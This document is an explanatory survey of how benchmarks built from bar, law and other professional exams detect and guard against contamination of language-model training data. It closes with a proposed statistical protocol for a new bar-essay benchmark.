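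On the tax problems, a fall in accuracy counted against the models because the researchers had recalculated the answers. With the reversed contracts, the researchers expected a fall, because they wanted to see whether the predictions would change with the text. A model that kept choosing the original clause would have been ignoring the reversed text. Readers therefore need to know whether a score on altered items was measured against the old answers or the new ones.

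Removing an input tests whether a model can answer without it, but can't distinguish memory of the item from knowledge of the law or a good guess. The artist's contract shows that the result also depends on how unusual the missing text is. Altering an input tests whether the model follows the supplied text or its memory when the two conflict. A model may have memorised the real section 12, and even the question about the boiler, but still pass the alteration test by applying the 60-day limit in the prompt. Passing is evidence that the model can apply a new rule, but it does not show that its score on the original exam was free of memory.

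Altering an item can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. New figures may require harder arithmetic than the examiner's round numbers. An edited sentence may contradict another the experimenter forgot to change. The model may also treat an unfamiliar rule as a misprint and correct it, which would be sensible if a client had misquoted a real statute. The tax experiment guards against this by instructing the model to follow the supplied text.

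Making the same change to an invented statute would help to measure how much difficulty the change itself adds. Suppose changing the time limit lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% on a well-known statute, and from 92% to 86% on an invented one of the same length and structure. The added difficulty probably accounts for six of the ten points lost on the well-known statute, and only the other four suggest interference from the familiar law.

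Researchers can also alter medical exam items, but changing the facts is easier than changing the rule. For example, doctors might have to halve the dose of an invented drug when a patient's kidney function falls below 30. If the original question gives a value of 60, the full dose is right, and lowering the value to 20 makes the half dose right. A model that memorised the original answer will now choose the wrong dose.

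Changing the threshold itself is more awkward when the drug is real. It is fair to ask a lawyer to apply a hypothetical statute with a 60-day time limit, because a legislature could set that limit by enacting it. But changing a guideline doesn't make a harmful dose safe, and a doctor who refuses to follow the altered version may be right. An experimenter could present the threshold as a fictional hospital's policy and ask what the policy requires, but that would test how well the model follows a document, which is only part of what a medical licensing exam is meant to test.

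## How legal and professional exam benchmarks guard against contamination

### GPT-4's bar exam result

In 2023, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the exam has multiple-choice questions, essays, and practical tasks such as drafting a memorandum or a letter to a client. It suited a test of professional skill because candidates have to write legal arguments as well as pick answers, but published past questions made contamination a risk.

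OpenAI's search for 50-character matches flagged none of the bar questions, but it could easily have missed reworded copies. If GPT-4 had trained on reworded copies of 20 bar questions, and the search had a 6.5% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all 20 about a quarter of the time (0.935²⁰ ≈ 0.26). The 6.5% figure is the catch rate of the best single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tested on programming problems.

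The later dispute over GPT-4's percentile among human candidates was a separate matter, about how to convert its marks.

Most people who build exam benchmarks can't run even this search. Some use new questions or split their data by date. Others rebuild published questions, search the web for copies, or simply warn that contamination is possible.

### New and private questions

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. The researchers had prepared with 249 public multiple-choice questions from five earlier exams. They had not seen the 2025 questions in advance, worked under the human candidates' time limits, and submitted whatever the models produced on a single attempt.

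The table gives results for the multiple-choice part, which had 50 questions with two or three options each. "With search" means the model used the team's own system for finding relevant judgments and commentary. The team ran the 2025 test without search after the exam.

| Model | Old questions, no search | New questions, no search | Old questions, with search | New questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
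| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 72.0% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 66.7% of the 30 it answered in time |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 65.9% | 64.0% | 77.4% | 70.0% |

Without search, all three models scored 2 to 6 points lower on the new questions. The standard error of each gap is about 7 points, so the results are compatible with either no benefit from memory or a substantial one. The examining committee also told the researchers that the exams differed in difficulty.

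With search, GPT-4.1's score fell by 14.4 points, more than twice the standard error. Its score on the old papers was probably too high, since the researchers had developed the search system on those papers and chosen it because it scored best on them. Memorisation is a less likely reason for the drop, because the same model lost only 5.9 points without search. New questions can reveal overfitting by researchers as well as memorisation by models. But as the Thai bar study showed, they don't rule out the possibility that a model has seen older questions with similar facts.

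Keeping questions private also guards against contamination. Al Zubaer and colleagues used student essays that had never been public. In the medical study where GPT-4 received half of each question, most of the official questions came from behind a paywall. Private questions can stay useful for years if nobody leaks them, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes or for resemblance to older questions.

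### Splitting past papers by year

Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice exam papers from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 paper. COLIEE also uses dates, but it restricts the models' release dates.

The exam has 175 points, and the pass mark in 2024 was 93. Many of the questions ask whether each of several statements is right, and candidates answer with a string of digits such as "211". Shin kept this format. For comparison, he trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on *JBE-QA*, which splits the same kind of question into single true-or-false statements.

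| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average score | Average score when it also checked its answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, five solved examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on single statements from *JBE-QA* | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on whole questions from 2019 to 2023 | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Training on whole past questions raised the score by 24 points on a paper that the training did not include. Training on the *JBE-QA* statements helped only when the model also checked its answers, even though there were many more of them and they came from the same exam. If the model had mainly learned law from the old questions, the statements should have helped without that check. Shin suggests that practice in the exam's format helped the model use knowledge it already had. In one example, the model trained on single statements gave four digits for a question with three statements.

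A model that has seen many past exam papers may have learned how to answer the exam, which would help it equally on old and new papers. Comparing its scores on the two sets would not reveal this, though it is arguably a legitimate skill.

The split keeps the 2024 questions out of the further training, but GPT-4.1 may already have seen them in OpenAI's original training. If further training draws out knowledge the model already has, it could also draw out remembered answers. The best version passed by an average of only 1.7 points, and the sample questions Shin prints are worth two to four points each, so one remembered answer could have decided whether it passed.

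### Rebuilding published questions

For the *LEXAM* benchmark, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) downloaded law exams dated 2016 to 2023 from the University of Zurich's public website. They split the multiple-choice questions into individual statements, recombined two to five statements at a time, and generated new sets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 options.

A model that has memorised the letter of the original answer gains no advantage on the altered questions. But these questions still contain the original statements, so a model that remembers which are true can work out the new answer. The open questions, which make up more than a third of the benchmark, don't have this protection.

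Fan and colleagues also tested seven models on 385 questions with five statements each, changing only the number of options. They wanted to see how far the models relied on guessing. These are some of the results:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
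| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |

The last column also gives a rough upper limit on memorisation. Five statements can be true or false in 32 ways, so the 32 options cover every combination. A model that had memorised whether each statement was true, and could use that memory, would answer correctly however many options there were. Gemini can therefore have memorised all five answers in usable form for at most about 36% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 for at most 16%.

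Partial memorisation is harder to limit. A model that can correctly classify three of the five statements as true or false can often eliminate all the wrong answers when there are four options, but not when there are 32. This applies whether the classifications come from memorised exam content or from knowledge of the relevant law.

*JBE-QA* removes the recombination entirely. Its 3,464 statements come from past papers on the Ministry of Justice's website. The researchers split the questions into statements to measure legal knowledge in more detail, not to prevent memorisation, and they report no contamination check or warning. A model that has memorised a statement and its official answer can repeat that answer.

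None of the 26 models correctly answered one item, which gives a little evidence about memorisation. In it, a man who lives alone burns down his own insured house and endangers the public, and the models must judge whether he has committed arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. He has, because the courts treat a building as uninhabited if only the offender lives there, and the Penal Code treats an insured house as someone else's. The best model relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and rejected the statement, whereas a model that had memorised the official answer would have accepted it. The researchers picked this item because every model failed it, so it provides very little evidence about the other 3,463.

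The researchers also warn that the official answers will not change when the law does. After an amendment, a model would score higher by remembering the old answer than by correctly applying the new law.

ESTBOOK, a benchmark of standardised tests for English-language admissions, makes lighter changes, described in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025). Its questions come from several kinds of published preparation material instead of one well-known book. The researchers rebuilt the tables, figures and audio clips, and removed page numbers and book-specific formatting. They list overlap with the models' training data as a limitation, because these steps do not eliminate it and they cannot search that data.

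The warning is reasonable, but tidying up published questions may do more to hide contamination than to prevent it. A model that has memorised a question will probably still recognise it without the page number. But a search for exact copies of the edited question might miss the original, and a completion test scored against the edited version might miss the memorisation. Designers who edit published questions should keep the originals for these tests.

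### Searching the web for each question

BenchMarker, a toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, searches the web for each item's question and correct answer. GPT-5 then checks the results for any page that contains the item in the same or nearly the same words. A page that contains only the relevant facts does not count.

They applied it to samples of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and found online 47% of the sampled items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 45% of those from MMLU, but almost none from HellaSwag. The MMLU figure is higher than the 29.1% reported by Li and colleagues, who counted only pages in Common Crawl. Items from student exams were online more often than others, and many of the copies were on flashcard and tutoring sites.

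Models did not reliably score higher on items for which a copy had been found. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models got 78% of these flagged items right and 76% of the rest, but accuracy was higher on the flagged items in only four benchmarks. It was lower in the other eight, including a set of SAT maths questions.

The average also depends heavily on HellaSwag, which had hardly any flagged items, and on SocialIQA, where the models got every flagged item right. Without those two, the averages are 75.5% and 75.9%. The strongest evidence of inflation comes from MMLU, where models got 85% of flagged items right and 75% of the rest, but the most widely copied questions may also be the easiest. Removing all flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models.

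Balepur and colleagues also compared BenchMarker's web search with Infini-gram, a tool that searches an index of public training corpora. They counted an item as contaminated if its question appeared word for word in the index. Infini-gram agreed with human annotators significantly less often than BenchMarker did, and they concluded that BenchMarker was better for finding out whether an item is online.

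That conclusion is fair, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding contamination. The annotators searched for each item on four search engines, so their labels recorded whether it was on the web. If an item is online but missing from a training corpus, the index correctly returns no match, but the comparison counts this as an error. For an open model with published training data, an index of that data gives more direct evidence than a web search.

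*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a way to run similar word-for-word searches at the scale of the web. It reports that most of the contaminated items found matched on both question and answer. Some were online because the benchmark had been compiled from the web, and others because a later quiz had reused the benchmark or a blog or research paper had quoted the item as an example.

Exam benchmarks can themselves cause contamination. The paper on *JBE-QA* prints a question on arson in English, with its answer and an explanation. A correct answer from a future model will therefore no longer be good evidence that the model understands Japanese arson law.

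### Scores with and without the law

Excluding BenchMarker, this survey covers six benchmarks since GPT-4's result: the Zurich exams, *JBE-QA*, Shin's dataset, the Polish exam, ESTBOOK and a set of Japanese bar essays. For at least two of them, researchers tested models with and without legal sources to measure how much the sources helped, not whether the models had memorised the exam.

The Polish team compared each model's unaided answers with its answers when given ten provisions found by a simple search. On the new questions, GPT-4.1 improved from 72% to 84%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 64% to 54%. Claude's fall shows that supplying a text can also confuse a model, so a small loss after removing a statute doesn't prove that the model had memorised the law.

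Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write answers to 21 published essay questions from 2021 to 2023. Seven legal experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers out of 100. All the prompts behind these averages included solved examples from other years:

| Model | Without statutes | With statutes |
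|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 17.6 |

o3 and GPT-4o scored low both with and without the statutes. The small difference between their scores is not a sign that they had memorised the law, because a model that scores low with the statutes has little accuracy to lose when they are removed.

The statutes also gave the models some of the solution. One of the researchers had chosen the relevant articles for each question with the help of published answers, and identifying those articles is part of the exam. An experimenter who wants to measure knowledge of the law alone should supply a whole chapter of the code, or the same set of articles for every question.

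Choi and colleagues report no contamination check, but their results suggest that the models were not reciting sample answers. The 189 answers scored 25.6 on average, and none reached 75. Of the models' 441 references to precedents, 295 were false. A recited sample answer would have cited real cases and earned far more marks. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Claude than for o3, which produced about 80% of the false references to laws and precedents.

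### The safeguards side by side

The figures in the last column differ in kind, so they can't rank the benchmarks by how contaminated they are.

| Source | Questions | Safeguard or related design choice | Figure that bears on contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's check of GPT-4 | Uniform Bar Exam | Search of the main training data | No bar questions flagged |
| Fan and colleagues | Published law exams, 2016–2023 | Recombined statements and added options | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 69% with 4 options, 36% with 32 |
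| *JBE-QA* | Published bar exams, 2015–2024 | None intended; splits questions into statements | None |
| Choi and colleagues | Published bar essays, 2021–2023 | None intended; compares scores with and without statutes | None measured directly; average mark of 25.6 out of 100 |
| Shin | Published bar exams, 2019–2024 | Trains on earlier years and tests on 2024 | None |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* | Published exams and a new one from 2025 | New questions; notes the risk of contamination | GPT-4.1 without search: 78% on old questions, 72% on new |
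| *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* | Published test preparation material | Mixed sources and light editing; states overlap as a limitation | Researchers could not check individual items |
| Balepur and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, some from student exams | Web search for each item | Copies found for 45% of MMLU and 47% of TruthfulQA |

### A protocol for a new bar-essay benchmark

Suppose a bar authority wants to publish a benchmark of essay questions, each worth 10 marks. It also wants to know whether models benefit from having seen its past papers, and whether a model grading the essays relies on memorised gold answers. A design like the following could answer both questions.

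The authority picks 80 past questions whose gold answers are public. For each, an examiner writes a new question on the same legal rule, with the same number of issues but different facts. A second examiner searches past papers and preparation books for similar questions, and rejects the new one if it resembles any of them too closely. Human candidates who have not studied the old questions then answer both sets, which shows whether the new questions are harder.

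**Decide how large a gap matters.** For each pair, the experimenter subtracts the model's mark on the new question from its mark on the old one. The same difference for a clean control model is then taken away, to correct for difficulty. If *s* is the standard deviation of the result across pairs and *d* is the smallest average gap worth detecting, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is about

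*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)².

If *s* is 3 marks, detecting a gap of one mark takes 71 pairs, so 80 leaves nine spare in case some questions prove faulty. Detecting a gap of half a mark would take 283 pairs. The 3 is a guess, which the authority should replace with an estimate from a pilot of 15 or 20 pairs.

**Remove or change one input at a time.** The baseline is each model's performance with its usual inputs.

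| Role | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Remove decisive facts, such as dates | To see whether the model supplies details it could not work out |
| Examinee | Remove the statute, if the exam provides it | To measure knowledge of the law |
| Examinee | Change the rule in the statute and rewrite the gold answer | To see whether the model follows the law it is given |
| Judge | Remove the gold answer | To see whether the loss is smaller on old questions than on new ones |
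| Judge | Remove the marking rules | To see whether it still follows the official division of marks |
| Judge | Replace the gold answer with a wrong one | To check that the judge uses the gold answer at all |

Removing facts from an old question is the most direct test of whether a model remembers it. In the boiler case, the experimenter would delete the dates of the delivery and the letter, then check whether the model still writes that Ms Okafor took 35 days. Removing the same kinds of facts from the new questions shows how often models guess such details correctly.

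If the model doesn't supply a missing detail for any of the 80 old questions, the 95% upper limit on how often it would do so for similar questions is about 3.7%. That limit applies only to details this prompt can draw out, and a model might still have memorised the legal conclusion without the dates.

Memorisation can be tested by comparing how much the judge's marking worsens on old and new questions when the gold answer is withheld. Knowledge of the law should help equally on both questions in a pair, whereas memory of a published gold answer can help only on the old one. Suppose the judge's marks differ from the examiners' by an average of 1.0 on both old and new questions when it has the gold answer. Without it, the difference rises by 0.6 to 1.6 on the old questions and by 1.0 to 2.0 on the new ones. Memory might explain why the increase is 0.4 smaller on the old questions.

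Forty of the pairs, with three essays on each question, would give 240 essays for this part. Some essays should reach a wrong conclusion by good reasoning, since these are hard to grade without the official answer. At least two examiners should mark each essay using the gold answer, and others should mark some of the essays without it. When calculating confidence intervals, the experimenter should resample whole pairs of questions, because essays on the same question are not independent.

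The experiment should include models whose exposure to the old papers is known. The clean control should be a comparably capable model that finished training before those papers became public. If no such model exists, the human candidates' results are the next best way to correct for difficulty. The experimenter should also deliberately contaminate an open model by training it on 40 of the old questions with their gold answers, then check that the tests can distinguish those 40 from the 40 left out. Web search must be off throughout.

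The gap should be reported with its uncertainty. Suppose the model under test averages 6.8 marks on the old questions and 6.1 on the new ones, while the clean control averages 5.9 and 5.7. The model's average drops by 0.7 marks and the control's by 0.2, so the corrected gap is 0.5 marks. With 80 pairs and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√80, or about 0.34, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2. Because this interval includes both zero and one, the authority could not claim that the old papers had raised the score, nor could it rule out a gain of a whole mark.

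The published results should also include:

- the dates on which the examiners wrote the new questions and the authority published the old ones
- the exact version of each model and its reported training cutoff
- the results of the search for similar older questions
- scores on old and new questions separately, for every change of input
- the number of refusals and unusable answers
- the judges' average marks as well as their agreement with the examiners
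- how well the tests detected the deliberately contaminated model.

The authority should publish only half of the new questions at first and keep the other half for testing later models.
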